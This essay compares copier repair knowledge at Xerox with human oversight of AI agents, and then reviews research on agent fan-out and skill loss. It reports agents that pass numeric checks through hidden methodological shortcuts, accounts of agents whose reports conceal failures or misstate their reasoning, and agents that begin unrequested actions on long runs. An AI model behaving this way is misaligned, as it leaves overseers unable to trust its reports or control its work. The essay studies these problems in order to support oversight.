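Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians helping to design the system turned the money down because they thought payment would encourage people to send in many tips rather than good ones. They asked for their names on the tips instead. One veteran had stopped sending in ideas after he phoned in a better way to install a machine, heard nothing for six months, and then saw it in a bulletin under the name of the person who had taken it down.

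The designers tested an early version of Eureka in France. They trained 40 technicians to use it and compared them with 40 similar technicians who didn't have it. After two months, parts costs and average service time were both about 10% lower in the Eureka group. The groups didn't differ significantly on the other measures, which included unscheduled maintenance calls and callbacks, so the faster repairs apparently held up as well as the slower ones. The lower spending on parts suggests the technicians were doing less shotgunning.

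The trial was small, with forty pairs over two months, and the Eureka group also received training and attention that the controls did not. It measured the technicians while they could use the database, so it can't show whether they became better at diagnosis or just looked up more answers. One user said that studying other people's workarounds had built his own skill. Many others checked Eureka before setting out so they would arrive with the right part.

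Xerox France gave Eureka to all its 1,300 technicians. Within a year the database was growing by about one approved tip a day, and 20% of the technicians had contributed tips. French service results, which had been average or worse, became 5–20% better than the European average. Canada launched its own version in early 1997 and soon had 1,900 tips covering 76 products. In June 1998, managers in the United States received CD-ROMs to hand out, with no hands-on training, and use spread slowly until technicians began recommending Eureka to one another. The system eventually reached all 25,000 technicians worldwide.

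Whalen and Bobrow, who helped build Eureka, put its savings at more than $100 million over a dozen years. That is only about $330 a year for each of 25,000 technicians. But the technicians also asked for Eureka, whereas most corporate databases are not requested by their users.

Eureka shows that a lot of diagnostic knowledge was relational and that people would write it down under the right conditions. Two people took four hours to diagnose the E053 fault, but what they found would have fitted on an index card and made a good tip.

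### What Eureka left out

Cox argues that the database kept the fixes but lost most of what interested Orr about the technicians' knowledge. Technicians often worked out the explanation of a hard fault in conversation, and a tip records only their conclusion. Someone with a fault that matches no tip needs the earlier part of the conversation, in which people try out interpretations and discard them.

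The database also had no place for local history. Orr had stressed that technicians knew each machine by its own past and setting, but a worldwide system can hold only what is true of a model in general. Orr's technicians also knew how to handle customers, whereas the tips were about machines. Brand agrees that most of this knowledge about customers was lost, and suggests that this was because technicians around the world worked on the same kinds of machines but each local team had its own customers.

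Cox's remaining complaint is about who owned the knowledge. A local team had shared its stories, and people became members by telling them. Eureka rewarded individuals with a reputation among thousands of strangers, and Cox doubts this could give anyone the same support. Using a written tip also requires an ability to interpret it that the database doesn't provide.

Cox had no direct knowledge of Xerox and worked from published accounts, and he grants that Eureka worked and saved money. The coated-paper tip shows that his contrast is a little too sharp. It included what to teach the customer and its author's contact details, so the technician could start a conversation. But his criticism seems right about what a database of fixes can hold. The damage from the omissions depended on whether technicians kept talking, and they did, partly because of a separate project.

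Orr's own remedy had been to give technicians more chances to talk. Xerox gave two-way radios to five work groups in Colorado, where many technicians spent their days driving alone between distant customers, and Orr studied the results for six months. The technicians insisted that managers stay off the air. They said the radios helped with diagnosis, parts, morale and training newcomers. When Orr asked whether a message system would do as well, they replied that typing can't convey the stress in someone's voice.

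Xerox headquarters wanted measurable savings. It considered paying for the radios by employing fewer technicians, and it cut the radios' range. According to an account that Cox cites, the company's early response to Orr's research was to put up posters telling people not to waste time on war stories. All the technicians eventually got radios, and one of them called the radios and the Eureka database the two best things Xerox had ever given them. Technicians apparently saw no conflict between the two. A company that had bought only the database would have had good reason to worry about Cox's criticism.

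### Runbooks, incident notes and agent logs

Teams that oversee AI agents mostly rely on three kinds of records. A runbook lists the steps for operating a system or dealing with a known fault. An incident note records what went wrong on one occasion and how someone fixed it. An agent log is an automatic record of what an agent did, usually including the commands it ran, the results, and some of the reasoning it produced.

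Suppose an agent imports suppliers' invoices every night, and the import sometimes fails. The runbook says to restart it. This works, but as with Xerox's directive documentation, the person following the instructions doesn't learn why. An incident note could add that the import fails when a supplier sends two files with the same timestamp, and that a restart helps because it gives the second file a new timestamp. This is relational knowledge, and an incident note is the best place for it. An overseer who has read the note can work out that restarting won't help if the timestamps come from the supplier's own system.

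A note includes the cause only if the writer finds it and thinks it worth recording, so a box marked "cause" on the form is useful, even if filling it in is a nuisance. It's also worth recording which explanations people tried and rejected, since this recovers some of the talk that Eureka's format left out. Notes like these take time, and Xerox expected technicians to write and check tips on top of their normal workload. In France, four out of five technicians had contributed no tips in the first year.

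Logs have the opposite weakness. They are complete about some things and take the overseer no effort to produce, so a team may feel that it has recorded everything. In the invoice example, the log might show that the agent tried three times and then renamed a file. It won't show that someone in finance builds a monthly report by hand and looks for that file by its old name. Collins's laser builders had an accurate circuit diagram, but it didn't show which distance mattered. The retiree at Los Alamos was adding this kind of information to test data years after the event. An overseer can do it with much less effort on the day, by writing two lines on which part of the log turned out to be important and what was unusual about that night.

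Somatic knowledge matters less in overseeing software than in repairing copiers, because overseers have no physical parts, such as rollers, to feel. The nearest equivalent is probably perceptual. An experienced overseer scrolling through a log stops at a line that looks wrong before being able to say why. This skill can't be taught through a runbook, but people can practise on old logs with known outcomes.

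Collective knowledge is the hardest to record because it changes as people use it. The finance department may prefer late invoices to duplicate ones in March and change its mind after an audit in April. A runbook can state the preference, but it will go out of date without anyone noticing, and an overseer who talks to the finance department every week will learn of the change before the runbook is updated. For a small team, this is probably the most serious gap in the written record. Xerox's database could leave out local history because thousands of technicians still remembered it. If one overseer out of four handles all the finance work, the team loses that history when that person leaves, even if the notes on timestamps are good.

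### Asking an AI system instead

A team can now give all of its runbooks, notes and logs to an AI system and ask it questions. Eureka's users had to search for the right tip and recognise it when they found it, but an AI system can match a vaguely described symptom to an old incident, combine several notes, and explain a term to someone who doesn't know it. It can also ask the user questions, as a colleague would.

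An AI system may recover some relational knowledge that nobody wrote down. A capable model that knew the physics could have looked at the plan for a TEA laser and asked how long the electrical lead was. A model could also interview an overseer after an incident and keep asking why, roughly as researchers do when they spend months putting expertise into words. How much people can write down depends partly on the effort it takes, and AI systems greatly reduce that effort.

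How well such systems diagnose unfamiliar faults is a separate question. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, gave six AI models 991 questions from Reddit about broken phones, broken computers and lost data. An AI judge scored their answers against reference answers from technicians with more than ten years' experience. The models gave useful help, but all six made substantial errors in diagnosing circuit boards and in choosing what to do first. They often suggested risky recovery steps before the user had secured the data. Newer models have since replaced these six and may well make fewer errors. The models also had no team's records to draw on, so the study is a poor guide to how they would do with such records.

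Better models won't remove the limits that come from the records. The 1991 expert system failed because it contained only the faults that were already in the book, and an AI system that relies on a team's runbooks will be most reliable on faults the team has already understood. The AI system can add general knowledge of software, which the expert system couldn't, but to learn that someone in finance looks for a file by its old name, it would have to read that person's messages or ask.

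Readers also need to know whether to trust what is written down. Orr's technicians judged a story by what they knew of the teller, and Whalen and Bobrow considered review by respected peers the crucial factor in getting people to trust the tips. An AI system that combines several notes into one paragraph removes the writers' names unless someone tells it to keep them. It should show who wrote each note, when, and whether anyone has checked it since. Otherwise the overseer may be like the young weapons designers after 1958, with a program that gives confident-sounding answers and no experienced colleagues nearby to say which ones to doubt.

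Agents can write incident notes too, and where they do most of the repairs, they will probably write most of the notes. Someone then has to decide which notes are right. At Xerox, the most experienced technicians, known as tigers, did this because they had fixed enough copiers to recognise a bad explanation. A senior designer at Los Alamos, whom *TRUTH is Generated HERE* calls Robert, foresaw the same problem in nuclear weapons design. Weapons designers had no equivalent of the lawyers' bar exam because nuclear tests had shown who was good. With the tests over, Robert wanted to know who would certify the next generation of experts.

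## How far does overseeing AI agents resemble repair work?

An overseer investigating an agent's mistake works much as Orr's copier technicians did, piecing together what happened from the traces it left. The two jobs are less alike in how people find out about a fault and in how long what they learn from it stays useful. A customer told the technician that the copier was broken, but an agent's faulty work often looks finished. There is also little evidence for the comparison, because few researchers have watched people oversee agents.

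### Fruit flies in a computational biology laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory work. The team wrote small tasks, such as computing a statistic or plotting a graph, that it could rerun with a different agent, model version or prompt. It examined the agents' outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work, to judge whether a scientist would accept the method as well as the answer.

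In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved forward with a small light on and off, using speeds that tracking software had estimated for each video frame. The laboratory normally averages the speeds for each fly, then averages those results across the group. The agent produced a tidy file, with figures within the range the team had set for a correct answer. The team discovered only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used a single fly, one with a lot of labelled data, to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

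The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with a different group of flies. A team that checked only the figures would have passed the agent in one case and failed it in the other, without knowing why it had got worse.

Ryo also described an error that can occur in a task about how flies walk. The agent has to label each moment as "stance", when a leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is moving through the air. It calculates the leg tip's velocity from its position in each frame, smooths it, and counts the leg as moving if the velocity is above a threshold. The labels only make sense while the fly is walking, which a second file records frame by frame, so the two files have to line up. The programming language Python counts from zero while MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one frame. The code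 still runs without errors, and the graph still looks plausible.

Ryo had a quick check for this task, a graph of the left and right front legs' movements. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong at an earlier step. A Xerox technician made a similar check by looking at the toner image on the belt to see whether a smear was already there. The graph would not reveal a one-frame shift, though, because the lines could still alternate. Someone has to suspect that error to catch it, usually because they have made it themselves.

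The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that a pass would show mainly that the scientists knew the method. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Outside a laboratory test, the prompt can contain the solution, but someone still has to know the method well enough to write it down.

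Passi and Singh conclude that auditing, monitoring and steering are all necessary and all limited. Auditing after a run can find a fault too late, and the records can be very long. In one study they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to answer which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. Monitoring during a run involves the same amount of information, with less time to read it. Steering, which means setting limits and giving guidance beforehand, requires people to foresee what the agent will get wrong.

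The cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh chose them to show how oversight becomes difficult, so we can't infer from them how often agents take such shortcuts. The team also had advantages over most overseers, because it had designed the tasks, knew roughly what the answers should be, and examined agents' methods as its job.

### What developers check instead of the code

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who had to deliver software. Some were very careful. One read and approved every line, because coworkers would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. But the researchers also found four common shortcuts.

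Some developers judged the agent's plan and assumed that the work had followed it. "I just look at the plan," one said, and what the agent did in between didn't matter to them. A plan to average the flies' speeds would also have looked fine. Other developers relied on passing tests. One thought nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were good enough and a person reviewed them and took full responsibility for them. The agent passed a test of this sort when its answer fell within the laboratory's acceptable range.

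Developers also skimmed, checking file names, method names or the agent's own summary for anything odd. They trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent produces. Experienced Xerox technicians also took shortcuts, skimming the official procedures for the likely faults. They could do this because they knew the machine. A developer who skims changes to familiar code has the same advantage, but the developer working in Go did not. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area seems the most worrying of the four shortcuts, because the person relying on the agent can't tell when it has failed. The interviews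 can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through.

Other experienced developers have similar worries. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much coding agents may do alone, 13 of 21 respondents named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named losing their own understanding of the code. *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control* (2025) is more reassuring. Its field observations of 13 experienced developers and survey of 99 found that they steer agents and edit their output because they don't trust a first attempt. These developers were all using 2025 models. Agents have since improved and should make fewer mistakes, but Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

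### Where the comparison holds

Like a copier technician, an overseer of AI agents works from incomplete evidence, some of it misleading. The technician had the customer's complaint, an error log and some bad copies, while the overseer has the agent's output, a log and the agent's summary. Passi and Singh found that an agent's records are scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and often don't show why it chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

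Overseers also face faults that no manual covers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that testers can't list everything an agent might do, because it is designed to choose its own steps. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it, and hours later made a different one elsewhere. Either decision might have been fine alone. A runbook has no entry for that kind of fault, just as Xerox's decision trees had none for faults their writers hadn't imagined.

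Overseeing AI agents most closely resembles repair work in diagnosis. Passi and Singh describe agents that complete only about 80% of a task. The overseer then has to work out whether the rest is routine tidying or a sign that the agent misunderstood the job, in which case the finished part may be wrong too. Orr saw this sort of reinterpretation in most hard repairs. The similarity suggests that overseers, like technicians, need practice forming and testing explanations.

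Help from colleagues probably depends on shared knowledge in the same way. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) analysed 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI. In two of them, the person received help and couldn't use it. A beginner rebuilt an application three times, unable to read the code well enough to see what had broken. Another person got two suggestions from a reviewer, followed the one that could go straight into an instruction, and gave up on the one that required judgement. Sato offers this only as a possible pattern, because it rests on two self-reported accounts. But it fits Orr's finding that a technician could tell the E053 story in a few sentences only because the listeners already knew what a dicorotron was.

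Overseers also tend to arrive after the event, as on-call software engineers have long done, but this resemblance to repair work is only partial. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over from a system that has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, in which the person has to notice that something is wrong. A service call is a handover, and the founder of PocketOS also faced one after a database was deleted. Ryo's team faced error detection, because nobody alerted them to the flies.

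We can learn much more from studies of repair about diagnosing faults than about noticing them. Their best lesson on noticing is that technicians taught customers what to look for and how to describe it. A team overseeing AI agents could do the same with the people who use the agents' work. For example, someone in finance who builds a monthly report from imported invoices may spot a strange total before any overseer does.

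### What changes when the machine is an AI agent

A company may replace the model behind an agent within months, and stories about the old model's behavior may then mislead people. Repair workers had a milder version of this problem, since a copier model stayed in service for years. The E053 story was about a new circuit board that made the technicians' earlier knowledge of shorted dicorotrons unreliable.

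Sato's study shows how hard it can be to tell whether a story is still true. Several people in the accounts complained that an AI system had undone a correction they had already got it to make. They blamed the way the system generates its work afresh after each request. Sato tested that explanation separately on two current models by setting a requirement, making an unrelated request, and checking whether the requirement had survived. It survived in all 15 trials that allowed a judgement, and in all eight trials of a harder version. So generating the work afresh isn't enough to explain the complaints, and the tests don't identify what does.

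This weakens the case for collecting war stories about a particular model's quirks and strengthens the case for recording the mechanism behind each fault, along with the date and model version. Knowledge of the workplace should last longer, since any model can mishandle the differences between Python and MATLAB or rename a file that finance needs. A team can also do as the laboratory did and turn old faults into tasks to rerun on each new model. The results would show which stories the team can retire.

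Another difference is that one model may fail the same way in many places at once. Copiers of one design shared faults too, but each machine had its own wear and its own users. Sessions of one model differ only in the instructions and material they receive, so if the model misreads an instruction, it may do so in every session that includes it. That makes a shared database like Eureka more valuable, because one overseer's discovery may apply to every agent the team runs.

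A second opinion is also less valuable when it comes from another agent. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. Two technicians working on a copier brought different experience to it, but two agents may use the same model, or models with similar training, and make the same mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not test whether agreement between agents was a good sign. Until a team has measured how often its own agents make the same mistake, a human colleague is the safer second opinion.

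Agents also work faster than people can read, which makes it more important to know where to look. The technicians were good at this. The one who began a call by going through the wastebasket didn't examine every copy the machine had made. Agents' speed also lets overseers run many more tests than Orr's technicians, who followed each new interpretation with a new test. A technician with an intermittent fault might wait hours for the copier to fail again, whereas an overseer can often run a job 20 times on a copy of the data, changing one thing at a time. Ryo's team checked both whether an agent succeeded with differently worded prompts and whether it succeeded repeatedly with the same one, since a single success shows only that it can sometimes do the task.

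Unlike a copier, an agent can give an account of what it did, but it may have caused the problem it is describing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. In Passi and Singh's view, asking an agent why it acted is a poor substitute for a reliable record. Technicians knew to check what customers told them against physical evidence, as when the wastebasket showed that the customer had reported the wrong fault, and overseers have even more reason to check what agents report.

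But another of the technicians' habits, relying on a complete explanation, is less safe with agents. When a fault came and went, such an explanation was often the technicians' best evidence that they had fixed it. Working one out from scattered facts took skill, so a technician who had one probably understood the machine. An agent can produce a complete and fluent explanation in seconds, whether or not it is right. An overseer should therefore ask what else would be true if the explanation were correct. For example, if matching timestamps are stopping the invoice import, two files with different timestamps should go through, and the overseer can test this.

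Finally, an agent gives the overseer nothing to hear or touch, so what Orr's technicians knew by sound and feel doesn't carry over. Some developers use the length of a run as a rough substitute, treating an unusually long one as a sign of trouble. One had noticed that after half an hour or an hour, an agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Ryo's graph of the legs is a better substitute because he chose it for the task. He also liked seeing the swing threshold as a line on the graph, though he accepted that a trained classifier, which could use more information, might be equally valid. Teams can build similar displays for their own agents, but someone who knows the work has to decide what to plot.

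### How many agents can one person attend to?

How much time an overseer has for diagnosis depends on the number of agents. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich introduced it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, as one of several measures for judging how much of a person's attention a robot needs. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore the robot's performance.

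Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can handle while the first runs alone, and the 1 is the first robot. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides activity time by interaction time without adding 1. The two forms agree if activity time covers the whole cycle, including the interaction. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a system for supervising drones, still uses the measure to choose test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

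Suppose an overseer can leave an agent alone for 20 minutes, and each check takes five. The overseer can then handle five agents, checking the other four while the first works alone. Checking all five takes the whole 25-minute cycle, which leaves no time to trace an odd result to its cause, write an incident note or read a colleague's.

Even five is optimistic, because Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper limit for identical robots that don't affect one another. Two agents changing the same software can easily break each other's work. People also need time to work out what is happening when they switch between robots.

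Waiting also reduces the number of agents one person can oversee. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one, or because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused most of the waiting, 63% of it in an easier session and 72% in a harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to interaction time in the formula, the predicted number of drones an operator could control fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the operators' software. If each agent in the example waits five minutes for attention, fan-out drops from five to three.

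More automation didn't remove the problem. The 36% fall came from a version in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed what the drones were doing. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but anyone designing a dashboard for overseers should consider the risk of this kind of distraction.

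Software agents also queue for human help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which two coding agents have stopped to wait for the same person. One has asked which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. An agent that asks something it could have looked up may delay another agent whose question only a person can answer.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, five agents keep the overseer busy 100% of the time, and four would take 80%. Three would take 60%, or 15 minutes out of every 25, leaving ten for everything else. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, repeats the programmer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents at once leaves a person worn out for the day by 11 a.m. The right number of agents varies, because both times in the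 formula depend on the job. But Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who studied several operators sharing a group of robots, also found evidence in simulations that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

A team working out its own fan-out will find neglect time hard to measure. People can see when a robot has stopped, but the agent that used one fly for the whole group seemed to be doing well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls what can follow oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than people can properly review and people come to approve requests by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it. To estimate neglect time accurately, the team would have to audit some runs in full and see how far errors had spread before anyone caught them.

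Interaction time is easy to measure but also easy to misread. An overseer who starts looking only at plans and test results might cut each check from five minutes to two. The formula would then allow 11 agents, although the overseer is probably catching fewer faults and learning less from each one.

The engineer Julien Danjou applies fan-out to coding agents and suggests letting several finish and reviewing them together, which saves some of the time and attention lost in switching between them. He writes in *the human is the new bottleneck* that he sometimes chooses to run a single agent for work that needs real thought. Long and colleagues suggest teaching people how to supervise, including how to divide the work, where to put checkpoints and when to step in. Both ideas should help on ordinary days, but a hard fault needs a long stretch of uninterrupted time. The two technicians who found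 the dead dicorotron behind the E053 code spent four hours on one copier. An overseer with five agents and no spare time could spend that long on one of them only by stopping the other four or letting them run unchecked.

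## How much skill is lost when automation does the work, and which skills go first?

An overseer who never has four hours to spend on a hard fault gets little practice at diagnosis, however experienced they are. How much that matters depends on how quickly people lose a skill. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, mostly by testing people who had stopped using a skill altogether. Pilots, doctors and accountants who still do their jobs with automated tools are closer to overseers, but fewer studies cover them, and most lack a test of their skill from before the automation arrived.

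### Skills that people stop using

The best-known figures come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. According to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), they pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which researchers had tested people before and after a period without using or practising a skill. The tasks varied widely, so Arthur and colleagues expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how far people's scores spread around the average.

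People retested within a day had lost almost no skill. After a year or more, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would then score about as well as the bottom tenth of the original group.

Little evidence supports that figure for a year. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2%, about four results, came from gaps of more than a year. Most of the tasks were also artificial, such as memorising nonsense syllables. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, included only research relevant to workplaces and found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. It found no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the size of the loss, but according to Tatel it had no gaps longer than 180 days.

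*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the largest meta-analysis so far, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. People lost about 0.08 standard deviations a month in accuracy and 0.06 in speed. They lost half of what they had gained from training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. All the skills had a physical component, like inserting a breathing tube, so these rates may not apply to reading an agent's log.

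Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy declined more than speed (1.02 standard deviations against 0.33). Tatel warns against comparing the two directly, because people can trade one for the other. Still, if the pattern holds for overseers, someone out of practice may keep finishing reviews at the usual pace but miss more faults, and a manager who tracks only the number of finished reviews would not notice.

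The 1998 study is the usual source for the claim that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. The average loss was 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. But Tatel reports that people in the workplace meta-analysis retained complex tasks better than simple ones on two of three measures of complexity, so the hardest thinking may not go first. They lost 0.26 standard deviations on tasks with many distinct steps and 0.50 on tasks with few. They lost 0.20 on tasks whose conditions keep changing and 0.61 on tasks whose conditions stay the same. Diagnosis is complex in both of these ways. One explanation for the better retention is that people have to think harder to learn a complex task, and so they remember it better.

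Some much older experiments give reason for optimism, because two typists who had lost some of their skill regained it in less time than they had needed to learn it. One, a researcher named Swift, taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. The other tested how fast he could relearn after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was past 80. So a team can probably retrain a lapsed overseer faster than it can train a new one, which makes it worth knowing who used to have which skills.

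All of this evidence has two limits. Many of the people studied had only just learned the skill, whereas an overseer may have spent fifteen years debugging. Arthur and colleagues also excluded any study without a clear period of non-use, but overseers seldom stop completely. They still read code and approve fixes, which may or may not count as practice.

### Pilots who still fly, but rarely by hand

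Airline pilots are in a similar position because they keep working while automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Their study built on a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The people in that earlier experiment could still handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

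The 747 pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In one part of the test they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this, but they mostly did it well. On the arrival, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed on seven. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed two of 32 speed assignments on basic instruments, but 12 of 32 with the help of an automatic throttle and a display that showed which control inputs to make.

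The pilots had much more trouble when Casner and colleagues took away the navigation computer and had them navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had trained extensively in this early in their careers, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they evidently remembered how to work the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot made no error of this kind. Casner and colleagues attributed the serious errors to pilots failing to check the chart regularly, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

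They also secretly switched off the system that normally announces instrument faults, then gave the pilots three such faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
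| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but fewer identified it, and many got into trouble first. When one altimeter was faulty, a working one was available on the other side of the cockpit, and all five pilots who didn't look at it left their assigned altitude. Fifteen pilots eventually identified the airspeed fault, but half of the group set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

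Pilots probably noticed problems more easily in the simulator than they would on an ordinary flight, because people expect something to happen when researchers are watching. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, offered no advice, which made diagnosis harder than with a real colleague.

The bigger weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers or compared them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so we can't tell how much of their poor diagnosis was lost skill. Three of the 16 didn't recall much early training in puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at diagnosing them. The navigation results are better evidence of loss, because every pilot had once trained in the skill and given it up.

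Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots could keep their mental skills by following along closely while the automation worked. About every two minutes, they asked each pilot what kind of thing they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. This could mean that attention preserves skill, or just that inattentive people make more mistakes whatever they have practised. With only 16 pilots, the true relationship could be much weaker or stronger.

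### Recent practice and total experience

Two larger studies examined which kind of experience predicts how well a pilot flies by hand. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had just passed a licence check. They had to fly an approach in cloud with one engine shut down and no autopilot, then abandon the landing. Examiners judged 22% of them tolerable but noticeably weaker than the rest.

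Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed, even after Ebbatson allowed for total flying hours (the correlation was 0.44). The pilots averaged only three such approaches that month. Total hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance. But pilots have some choice about when to switch off the automation, so those who are good at flying by hand may do it more often.

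Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, largely avoided this problem by comparing short-haul pilots with long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month. They chose 126 airline pilots at random and had each fly a precision approach by hand. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of how closely a pilot kept to the correct path, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total experience or time since flight school. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as fatigue, but random selection and a much larger sample make this the strongest of the aviation studies on the value of recent practice.

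This result is compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding that handling skills were mostly intact, because the two studies measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured smaller deviations from an ideal path. A pilot can be measurably rusty and still land safely, which is roughly how Casner and colleagues describe their pilots.

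*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported a worse result. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline transport certificate. The pilots had believed they were still highly skilled. By contrast, *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots* (Puentes) found no significant difference between traditional and highly automated flight decks in voluntary incident reports involving manually flown approaches. This is weak evidence of safety, since pilots choose what to report, but it suggests that a lower simulator score doesn't always mean more problems in flight.

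For a small team, the most useful finding is probably that total experience is only weakly related to current skill. If engineers are like pilots in this respect, then when an agent fails badly, someone with four years' experience who traced a fault last week could be a better person to call than the most senior engineer, who has twenty years' experience but hasn't traced a fault since the team began using agents.

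### The colonoscopy study

Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy in Poland has become the standard example of AI causing deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how four endoscopy centres introduced an AI system that flags possible adenomas, or precancerous growths. Budzyń and colleagues then looked back at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The confidence interval for that six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the real effect could be small or large.

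The comparison used actual patients and an outcome that matters to them, and unlike most of the pilot studies it had a measurement from before the automation. But the centres did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and there was no group of similar doctors who never got it. If patients in the second period were younger or healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even with no change in skill. A busier clinic could have had the same effect by making doctors hurry. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

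Detection fell most in the centres that started with the highest rates, but chance alone could produce some of that pattern. The researchers said in The Hospitalist that the pattern surprised them, because they had assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected. However, a centre with an unusually high detection rate over three months will tend to have a more ordinary rate in the next three, whether or not it starts using AI.

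Even if AI did cause the fall, it may not have eroded the doctors' skill. Lenharo (2026) explains in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the doctors had the AI on some days and not on others. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the figures work out to about 42 unassisted procedures per doctor in the first period and 34 in the second. Their detection rate fell by a fifth in three months while they were still doing the task every few days. That is hard to reconcile with the slow decline researchers find when people stop using a skill entirely.

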